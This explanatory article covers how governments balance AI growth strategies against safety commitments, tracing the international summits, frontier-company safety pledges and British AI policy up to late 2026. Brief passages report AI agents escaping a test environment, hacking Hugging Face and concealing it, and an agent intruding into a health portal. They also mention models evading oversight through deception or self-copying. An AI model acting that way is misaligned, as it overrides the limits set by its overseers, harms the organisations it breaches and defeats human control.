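# Government AI growth strategies and their conflict with safety commitments

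## What governments mean by growth and safety in AI policy

AI policy is the body of laws, plans, budgets and public institutions through which governments try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Most governments want AI to make their countries richer, and they also want to keep it from doing serious harm. Nearly 70 countries have national AI strategies or policies, according to *How governments are driving AI adoption for economic growth*, an OECD web page summarising a Google report. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

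Governments have changed how much weight they give to growth and safety. At the first international summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, they talked mostly about danger. Over the next two years, many came to describe AI mainly as a source of growth, and in 2026 some partly returned to their earlier focus on danger.

### What an AI growth strategy contains

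An AI growth strategy is a government plan that treats AI mainly as a source of investment, productivity and national advantage. These strategies contain similar elements across governments. In Britain, the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) at the request of the technology secretary. The European Union launched its AI Continent Action Plan in April 2025, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* that July.

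All three plans call for more computing capacity, because training AI models and running them for millions of users both require data centres full of specialised chips. Clifford recommended that Britain expand the capacity of its public research computers at least twentyfold by 2030. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI. The €200 billion is pledged investment, meaning money that governments or companies have announced but may not have spent or turned into working data centres.

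Data centres also need land and a great deal of electricity. The White House says American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s and proposes faster permits and a bigger grid. Clifford proposed AI Growth Zones, where data-centre builders get quicker planning decisions and help with power connections.

Growth strategies also cover data and skills. Governments hold health, scientific and administrative records that AI developers want to use, and Clifford asked ministers to pick at least five valuable public datasets to open up. He also wanted Britain to train tens of thousands of AI specialists by 2030 and set up a team to recruit a few top researchers. The Commission plans more AI degrees and easier migration for skilled workers.

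Governments can also support AI companies by buying their products, since the state is often the largest customer in the country. Purchases by hospitals, schools and ministries give young companies revenue and let others see the products in use. Clifford also wanted private firms to adopt AI, and wrote that this could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030 through innovation and higher workplace productivity.

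Lighter rules are the last ingredient and matter most for safety. The White House's list of policies begins with removing "red tape and onerous regulation". Clifford praised Britain's existing "pro-innovation" approach and urged ministers to preserve it. This approach is called a light-touch regime. It relies on existing law, guidance and voluntary cooperation, and adds few new duties or penalties for AI. Under such a regime, a hospital that uses AI to read scans must still obey the same medical and privacy rules as before.

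One tool of such regimes is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which firms test products under relaxed or adapted rules. Clifford suggested going further if ordinary regulators proved too timid. A central body could then license trials that override a sector's rules, and it would take on the liability for anything that went wrong.

Growth strategies usually contain some safety policy as well, so their titles are a limited guide to what they cover. The White House included research into how AI models work internally and how to control them in its strategy, and Clifford recommended more money for Britain's AI Safety Institute.

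### What counts as a safety commitment

A safety commitment is a promise by a government or company to find, limit or report the dangers of AI. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for the British parliament, that the UK government takes AI safety to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. Researchers still disagree about which harms are likely and what would prevent them. It is more useful to compare governments by what happens to anyone who breaks a safety commitment.

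In May 2024, leading AI companies agreed to the voluntary pledges in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more companies had joined by February 2025. Each company pledged to set limits on the risk it would tolerate, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below those limits. Each company chooses its own limits, and there is no penalty for breaking the pledge.

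A government can also do its own testing. An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without power to compel or forbid anything. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the early institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. Their staff tested, for example, whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The British institute had £100 million until 2030, while the American one had $10 million for 2024 and 2025. The EU's AI Office does similar testing but is also a regulator that supervises the whole European AI market. According to the think tank CEPA, Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes.

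An institute without legal powers depends on companies to give it access. If a company refuses, the institute can do little more than complain.

Statutory duties are the strongest form of safety commitment. California's Senate Bill 53, which the online archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. California's legislators said they did not rely on voluntary action because, although the big companies already published safety plans, not all of them reported consistently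 or in enough detail.

The Californian act does not require the state's approval before a release, and a law could go much further. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists powers that Britain lacks, including a legal right of access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and the power to stop a dangerous system.

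Many of these commitments cover only frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term is hard to define in a statute. At Bletchley, governments defined a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. That definition keeps up with progress, but a company cannot easily tell in advance whether its model will qualify. California's definition instead covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later rounds of training.

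California's threshold is clear but already out of date. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the models the AI company Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. A model can therefore be among the best in the world and still fall outside California's definition. The legislators foresaw this problem and required a state department to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definition.

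### Why growth and safety may conflict

The conflict hypothesis is that binding safety duties reduce a country's growth, so a government that wants more of one must accept less of the other.

Compliance costs are the simplest reason to believe it. Firms have to pay for tests, documentation and lawyers, and much of this expense is the same whatever their size. Suppose a rule costs every developer £2 million a year. A start-up with revenue of £20 million would lose 10% of it, while a company with £20 billion would lose 0.01%. The rule might then unintentionally protect the larger company from its competitors. Even *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues against the idea that countries must sacrifice safety for speed, grants that digital regulation can impose real costs, especially on smaller firms. California's revenue threshold is one attempt to deal with this.

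Delay itself causes losses. If a safety review takes four months and a better model comes out every six, customers spend most of their time using a nearly obsolete product. People who might have benefited from a new medicine or a cheaper service also wait. Google's report calls these losses "missed uses" and lists them alongside misuse as something governments should guard against.

Finally, a company that dislikes one country's rules may build its next laboratory or data centre in another, since software crosses borders easily and investors can choose among countries. It may also stay where it is and not sell its newest product in the stricter country. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that a national AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models. This worry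 is greater for a medium-sized market, which a company can skip more easily than one the size of the United States.

Fear that companies will leave can weaken rules even if no company ever moves. Each government expects its neighbours to be lenient and decides that being strict is too risky, and it may never find out whether companies would have left.

If the hypothesis is right, places that adopt strict rules should see less investment or later product launches than similar places that do not. Economists can look for these effects by studying earlier technology laws and where AI spending occurs.

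### Why growth and safety may support each other

The complement hypothesis is that well-made safety rules raise growth, or at least that growth will disappoint without them.

The argument usually starts from trust. AI makes a country richer only if people use it, and they may refuse to use what they do not trust. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that AI will not spread through Britain's economy, and so will not bring its benefits, if people distrust it. Lucilla Sioli, head of the EU's AI Office, made the same argument, quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025): "You need the regulation to create trust, and that trust will stimulate innovation."

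Even a buyer who trusts a product may hesitate without legal certainty. For example, a hospital's lawyers might advise it not to buy a diagnostic system yet because it is unclear who would pay if the system missed a tumour. A clear liability rule lets the purchase go ahead, even if the hospital is the one that must pay, because the hospital can then insure itself. Clifford made a similar argument in the UK government's plan, citing sandboxes for financial start-ups as evidence that regulation can help an industry grow.

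An accident at one AI company can also hurt the rest of the industry. In the summer of 2026, as Rough recounts, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment, hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. After such an event, customers grow wary of other AI companies too, and politicians may rush to write harsher rules than they otherwise would have. Because a careless company suffers only part of this harm, it has too little reason to be careful. On this argument, a rule that forces every company to take precautions protects the industry from its most careless company.

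If this hypothesis is right, adoption should rise faster and serious accidents should be rarer where rules are clear and people believe someone enforces them.

Both hypotheses could be true at once. The conflict hypothesis is mostly about the companies that build AI and where they invest, while the complement hypothesis is mostly about the far larger number of organisations that might use it. The same rule could drive away an AI laboratory and reassure thousands of hospitals. Much also depends on the rule itself, since a vague one adds burdens without giving anyone certainty. Clifford's plan states both that bad regulation could hold back adoption in medicine and that good regulation could speed it up.

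### Words, law, institutions and money

Announcements are the easiest part of policy to observe. Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures*, scored the strategies of 56 countries, partly by weighing the language of ethics and regulation against the language of growth and innovation. The resulting groups did not match the familiar blocs, with Germany placed alongside Saudi Arabia, and the United States alongside Sweden and Bangladesh. Such scores measure what officials wrote on one occasion. The American result rests on the 2025 action plan, and Antoine and Chalmers acknowledge that the shorter legislative proposals of March 2026 would have placed the country differently.

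Governments can change how they label AI policy without changing the law or any institution's powers. At its launch, the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan had "regulatory simplification" as its fifth pillar. A year later, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* listed the fifth pillar as "trustworthy AI". Neither label amends European law. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became a network for "measurement, evaluation and science" in December 2025. The new name may well signal a change of priorities, but the British, American and Japanese institutes lost no regulatory powers, because they had none to begin with.

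Governments also don't always pass the AI laws they promise or set aside money for the strategies they announce. Britain's Labour Party told voters in 2024 that it would pass a law binding the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not done so by October 2026. The European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report* found that 24 of the 27 EU countries had a national AI strategy, but fewer than half had a budget dedicated to it.

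Four questions keep these things apart when one compares countries:

1. What did the government say about AI, and did its language change?
2. What law did it make, weaken, postpone or drop?
3. What happened to the body that oversees AI: its name, its powers, its staff and its budget?
4. What economic gain did the government promise, and how much of the money was a pledge?

A government can change how it describes its AI policy without changing its safety rules. The fictional country of Norland, for example, requires AI developers to report serious accidents within fifteen days and has an AI Safety Agency with forty inspectors. A new government renames it the AI Opportunity Agency and publishes a strategy that emphasizes growth throughout. Newspapers report that Norland has given up on AI safety, even though the reporting law is still in force and the inspectors have kept their jobs and budget.

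Suppose instead that the government had kept the old name and praised safe and trustworthy AI at the start of every speech. Suppose also that, with little publicity, a clause in its budget bill abolished the fine for failing to report accidents, and the agency stopped replacing inspectors who left. A company that hid an accident would then pay no fine, even though the government's speeches sounded the same as the year before.

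## The international AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The international AI summits are useful for studying what governments say about AI, because they mainly produce statements. None of the four held since 2023 created a duty that a court could enforce. Governments evidently still thought the wording of the declarations mattered, because they bargained over each one and some refused to sign.

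### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park and called it the AI Safety Summit. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control them.

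In the Bletchley Declaration, governments made modest commitments on AI risk. They agreed to identify shared risks, study them together and write risk-based policies at home, while accepting that those policies might differ. They encouraged frontier developers to be open about how they measured and reduced dangerous capabilities, but set no limit on what anyone may build. The declaration also says more about growth than its reputation suggests, since the signatories favoured "pro-innovation" regulation and wanted AI to help developing countries catch up.

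The more concrete results came alongside the declaration. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had launched the world's first AI safety institute, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the science of AI risk. Four leading developers also agreed to open their models to testing before release. Politico reported that by late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the British institute that access. Computer Weekly asked the government whether voluntary commitments were enough given this record, and the government replied that the new agreements in Seoul "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

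### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration that listed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as "interrelated goals", and agreed to build a network of AI safety institutes.

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces with the leaders' text. The ministers were more specific about danger than anyone had been at Bletchley. They described models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready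 before the next summit, in France.

China signed neither text, though *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that it did not rule out taking part later. The Seoul summit also produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies made the most specific promises of any summit.

### Paris, February 2025

France dropped "safety" from the title and called its meeting the AI Action Summit. Much of the news was about money, including €109 billion pledged for investment in France. The final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, covers access to AI, market concentration, jobs and the environment. Its most tangible results were a platform to support public-interest AI projects and an observatory to track AI's energy use.

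The Paris summit statement has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks named in that paragraph are those to "information integrity". The statement omits the risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain refused. According to CEPA, they argued that it would slow innovation and did too little on security. The statement imposed no duties on anyone, so it is hard to see how it could have slowed innovation. The security complaint is more plausible, because the text contains nothing specific about national security.

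The American vice president, JD Vance, attacked the whole approach in his speech at the summit. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and argued that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Vance wanted international rules that help companies create AI, criticised the EU's privacy and online-content laws, and warned against "ideological bias" in AI systems.

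The Paris statement touches on misinformation, diversity and climate change, which may explain the American refusal to sign it better than anything it says about safety. As Kraus points out, some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and the Trump administration later proposed removing all three topics from a federal guide to AI risk.

People worried about advanced AI disliked the summit for the opposite reason. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it a "missed opportunity" and asked for more urgency about the risks.

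### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series to be held in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) notes in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund for rural development as endorsers. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) instead gives 89 countries and the EU. The United States and Britain signed this time, as did China, Russia and Iran.

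The signatories had little reason to refuse, because they mostly "take note" of voluntary projects: a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses for other countries to copy, and a shared library of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. For security, they look to "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. The text does not mention frontier models, weapons or loss of control.

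Companies also made new promises in Delhi. According to DT Next, leading frontier developers and Indian firms such as Sarvam agreed to improve understanding of how people use AI, partly to inform policy on jobs, and to evaluate models in more languages and local contexts. This work would produce useful information, but it does not require companies to withhold a model that is too dangerous, as the Seoul pledge does.

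India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, defended the new commitments as part of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance" that balances innovation with equity. He has a good point, because most countries have no frontier developer to supervise. Countries such as Nepal and Mozambique need AI diplomacy to provide affordable computing power, internet connections and trained people, and the Delhi declaration focuses on those needs. Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie Endowment collection, describes the same move from frontier risks at Bletchley towards "diffusion, adoption, and development outcomes" in Delhi. Twelve African countries endorsed the Delhi declaration, up from three at Bletchley.

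But the wider membership doesn't explain why the Delhi declaration dropped the risks. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia, the Philippines and India itself all signed the Seoul ministers' statement, which discussed biological weapons and loss of control at some length. That statement also had separate parts on innovation and on sharing the benefits of AI with developing countries, so one text could evidently cover both risks and benefits. Because endorsing the Delhi declaration required nothing of a government, the 87 signatures are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem.

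### Counting the words

As CEPA reports, the Delhi declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety". The table compares its word counts with those of the earlier declarations. For Seoul, it covers the leaders' text without the annex. The counts are approximate and were made by hand. They include headings, plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", but not titles or lists of signatories. The count for "access" includes "accessible" and "accessibility".

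| Declaration | Approximate length in words | Risk | Safe, safety | Growth | Innovation, innovative | Access | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 1,135 | 17 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 680 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris, 2025 | 795 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 915 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

The word "risk" became less frequent with each summit's text, even after accounting for length. It appears more than a dozen times per thousand words in the Bletchley declaration, about 6 times in Seoul's, about once in the Paris statement and never in Delhi's.

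Surprisingly, the word "growth" is rare throughout the summit texts and no more common in Delhi than at Bletchley. CEPA describes the core promise of Delhi as "growth and diffusion", but the vocabulary supports only "diffusion". Governments stopped writing about danger and turned to access and voluntary cooperation.

Counts like these depend heavily on the document chosen. The Seoul leaders used "risk" 4 times in their declaration, but their ministers used it 22 times the next day. Reading only the leaders' declaration would give the false impression that interest in risk had collapsed within six months of Bletchley.

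Readers also can't tell from a word count why a word is missing. After Vance's speech, any host who wanted an American signature had a good reason to avoid "safety", whatever the host believed about the dangers. A government could also endorse the Delhi text and continue testing whether models can help people make bioweapons. The counts do show which language a large group of governments would accept together, and by 2026 that language no longer included the word "risk".

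### National strategies and the G7

Two texts can also mean much the same thing in different words, so Antoine and Chalmers scored each text as a whole instead of searching for keywords. They studied 56 national strategies from x.Machina, a policy database they co-founded, using eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They weighed ethics and regulation against growth and innovation, and measured how much each strategy stresses practical delivery, such as public services and data infrastructure.

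Sorting the countries by their scores on all eight themes gave four groups. Britain was in a growth-oriented group with the United States. France and South Korea were in a group that put more emphasis on ethics and regulation. India was with China and Japan in a group that stressed the economy and public services. The fourth group was small and touched only lightly on every theme.

The UK hosted the summit about safety but has a growth-oriented strategy, while France hosted the Paris summit, with its billions for data centres, but has a strategy that leans towards ethics and regulation. A summit's tone therefore seems to be a poor guide to its host's own plans, although the study used each country's most recent document, which may be newer than its summit. The study also can't show whether there has been a shift away from safety since 2023, because it covers a single point in time and has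 no theme for safety.

The G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies plus the EU, is better for that purpose because its membership stayed the same. Kraus traces its statements back to 2016, when they were mostly enthusiastic about AI. The tone changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In 2023 the G7 produced the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that covers tests for biological threats and for models that could replicate themselves. The G7's 2024 documents paired risks with benefits.

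In June 2025, at a summit in Canada, the leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity that does not contain the word "safety". The main concerns it raised were the strain on power grids and the danger of being left out of the AI revolution. No poorer countries had joined the group, so the hosts' defence of the broader summits cannot explain this change.

Kraus attributes much, but not all, of the shift to the Trump administration. France had changed its position earlier. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose models, about 18 months after proposing such rules itself. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former French digital minister, warned that the cost of complying with EU law could kill the company. Competition with China and growing evidence that AI was profitable also contributed.

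### What became of the Seoul company commitments

The companies that signed in Seoul each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. In such a framework, a company explains which severe risks it looks for, how much risk is too much, and what it will do if a model reaches that point. Under the text the UK government announced, companies could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

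METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that sixteen companies signed at first, four joined later, and twelve have published a framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that more than half of the frameworks were announced in 2025, so the deadline may have helped.

The other eight companies broke their promise, including all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. An undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six companies with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

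All twelve published frameworks also scored poorly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which graded them against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

The standards are harsh for a young industry, and the grades measure what companies wrote down, not how they behaved. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 54%, so the low marks weren't inevitable. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which was central to what they had promised in Seoul. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks over time without a clear justification.

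Anthropic loosened its own framework on 24 February 2026, three days after the Delhi summit ended. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and presents many of its plans as public goals instead of hard commitments.

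Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests could not show clearly whether models had crossed the danger thresholds, and because some of the strongest protections might be impossible without help from governments. It also wrote that governments had moved slowly on safety and that policy had shifted "toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth". This is unusually direct evidence that growth-first politics can weaken a company's safety commitments, but it is the company's own account, and any company in a race has commercial reasons to want more freedom. Anthropic did explain the change in public, as the Seoul text requires, and added regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

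Parts of the Seoul promise have become law. California and New York now require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act by signing a code that requires one. Stelling and colleagues note that, under California's act, it is unclear what would count as a developer breaking its own framework. A company that writes a vague framework may therefore be hard to punish even where the law is binding.

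Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, the year Britain chairs the G20, and the United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028. CEPA expects countries that can offer others computing power, training and money to have the most influence there.

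## The United Kingdom: the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the postponed AI bill

Britain has urged other countries to take the dangers of frontier AI seriously since the 2023 Bletchley summit, yet it has no law on frontier models. The Labour Party promised one in 2024. In its first year in office, Labour mostly argued that existing regulators could handle AI, and by December 2026 it was warning that Britain might lose access to the best American models if it passed a law.

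### An institute first, a law later

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Sunak did not want to rush into regulation, and argued that the state had to understand AI before regulating it. The institute would build that understanding by testing models that companies agreed to share.

MPs soon worried that companies would not share enough. Computer Weekly reports that in 2024 the chair of the Commons science committee wanted the next government to "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed.

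In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". According to the campaign group ControlAI, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, said Labour would make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. The King's Speech that month, which set out the new government's legislative plans, mentioned the idea but did not name a bill.

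### Fifty recommendations

Keir Starmer's government published Matt Clifford's Action Plan in January 2025 and agreed to take forward all 50 of its recommendations. Clifford mostly wanted regulators to be more helpful to industry. He asked ministers to tell them to make safe AI innovation a priority. He also wanted every regulator to report each year on how it had enabled growth through AI, but he did not ask for a similar report on the harm it had prevented.

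None of the 50 recommendations was to pass a law on frontier models, so the government could have carried out every one and still broken its manifesto promise. In its formal response, the government went a little further than Clifford by promising, as ControlAI notes, to make the institute a statutory body, meaning one that Parliament sets up by law and a minister cannot simply close.

In February 2025, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed the institute's remit and brought it closer to the priorities of the new American administration.

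In January 2026, the government counted 38 of the 50 actions as met within a year, which is quick for a government programme. But the government was assessing its own progress, and a department can complete an action by launching a scheme or publishing a plan, long before AI saves a hospital any money.

The promised AI law moved much more slowly than the action plan. Most of Clifford's recommendations needed money, planning decisions or a new team, which ministers can provide themselves. A law on frontier models needs parliamentary time and an agreed definition of a frontier model. It would also apply to the same companies whose investment the government was trying to attract.

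Ministers also had an argument of principle. In *AI Security Institute*, a written reply to an MP who had asked about statutory powers for the institute, technology minister Clark (2025) called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and said most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use by the expert regulators who already oversee each sector.

Sector regulation works well for much of AI. A medical regulator knows more about scans than a general AI regulator would, and it can already take a dangerous device off the market. But sector regulation does not cover the dangers that Labour's promise was about. If a model escapes from its developer's test environment, it may not be in use at any hospital or bank, so no sector regulator would be responsible for it. Clark's word "most" allowed for an exception, and frontier models were the obvious candidate.

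The government did legislate against AI harms with obvious victims in the UK. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to a ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without their consent. Such a law punishes people who misuse a finished product and requires much less of the laboratories that build frontier models.

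By the summer of 2026, ministers were also describing in more detail the growth they wanted. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records a July hearing at which Narayan said Britain would not spend huge sums of public money on its own large language model. He said it would back a few areas of research where it was already strong, such as drug discovery and computer vision, and put most of its effort into getting organisations to use AI.

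Narayan thought Britain could gain bargaining power by first securing enough foreign chips, then buying from more suppliers, and in time making some products that other countries needed. He had personally negotiated for 100,000 specialised AI chips to come to Britain. The strategy accepts that Britain will depend on American models and chips for years, which is relevant to what ministers later said about regulation.

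### Testing by invitation

The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical specialists and an excellent reputation. But developers give it access voluntarily, so they decide which version of a model it sees, how long it has and how much it learns about the model's training. If the institute finds something alarming, it can tell the company and ministers, but it cannot delay the release. It also has a reason to be tactful, because it needs the same company's cooperation for the next model.

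MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, found in July 2026 that the AI Security Institute was disconnected from regulatory action, so Britain could identify a risk without being able to prevent it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release.

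For a while, the voluntary arrangement seemed to work. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons in May 2026 that the institute was one of the few laboratories in the world to engage with every frontier company before deployment, including Anthropic over its Mythos model.

Seven weeks later, at the July hearing, the Labour MP Liam Byrne told ministers that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to some advanced models. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States. The institute therefore depends on the American government as well as on the companies, since a developer that wants British scientists to test its model may not be free to let them.

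By October, Britain had regained pre-release access to the most powerful models through diplomacy. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said the government had worked with the laboratories and the American government "to retain access". The institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among other models. Britain might have to negotiate for access again.

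### A new government in July

Starmer's government explored a safety law during 2026 but had not produced one when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July. Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for AI policy, and the work on the law was lost as a result.

AI still became more prominent in the new government. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Narayan had been a junior minister, the Minister for AI Opportunities. Burnham made him Minister for Artificial Intelligence, let him attend Cabinet and gave him a post in both the Cabinet Office and an enlarged business department. An AI Taskforce under the science minister, Lord Vallance, now reports directly to the prime minister.

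It is unclear whether this change helped or hurt AI safety. Narayan has more influence than before, and the Cabinet Office is well suited to work on emergencies. But he also answers to a department that mainly handles trade and investment, led by a business secretary who opposes a law on frontier AI.

MPs soon asked the new minister about both safety and the author of the Action Plan. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked in a letter of 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

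She also asked about Clifford, who had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic but intended to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and what would stop Anthropic from learning commercially valuable information through ARIA. She also asked whether a conflict could be too serious to manage by excluding Clifford from particular decisions. She requested a reply by 18 September and said she would publish it.

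Her complaint was about ARIA, and nothing in the letter suggests that Anthropic influenced the plan Clifford wrote in 2025. Still, the case shows how small Britain's circle of AI experts is. Clifford advised the prime minister on AI and urged him to preserve light-touch regulation, then went on to lobby for Anthropic, one of the companies that a frontier AI law would bind.

### The October amendment

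On 8 October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover. Four days later, Narayan announced what the government had agreed. He wrote that Britain "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own products, and said at Imperial College London, "We will legislate wherever necessary."

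As part of his programme, Narayan extended the work of government teams that had used frontier models to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments. He also started to plan for emergencies in which AI agents cause serious harm. He sought new legal powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords. The bill protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water from cyberattacks.

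The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October. The critical article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) gives the fullest account of the proposed powers. Ministers could inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to run their own tests. They could impose sanctions on a company that refused, wherever it was based.

These powers could apply to an AI developer if an energy company or data centre relies on its model, because the model and its developer could count as a critical supplier under the bill. The same could apply to a product built on an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run.

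Ministers still have to decide most of the details. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government will consult industry and then write secondary legislation, which is law that ministers make under an act of Parliament. Narayan wanted to cover near-miss reporting, AI risks across essential services, and investigations after serious incidents. Until the secondary legislation exists, a developer cannot know what it must report or which tests it must run.

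As Muncaster notes, the security company Palo Alto Networks warned that a reporting rule would depend on how ministers defined "frontier" and "incident". It added that companies can only report breaches they notice. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian health portal had taken months to come to light.

A separate set of amendments from August would go further in one respect. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that a senior minister could, on national security grounds, order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier or to disable products they had already installed. The government based these powers on those it had used against the Chinese company Huawei. They could presumably apply to an AI developer, but they would protect power stations and hospitals, and the developer could still sell its model to everyone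 else.

Smith objects that the government introduced such broad powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, when Parliament had perhaps one day to examine them. The complaint is fair whether one wants strict AI laws or none, because a clause that leaves the difficult choices to ministers can lead to very strict rules or almost none.

Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. However ministers use the new powers, the bill is about essential services and cyber risk, and it is much narrower than the law Labour promised. That law was to place binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models because of what those models can do.

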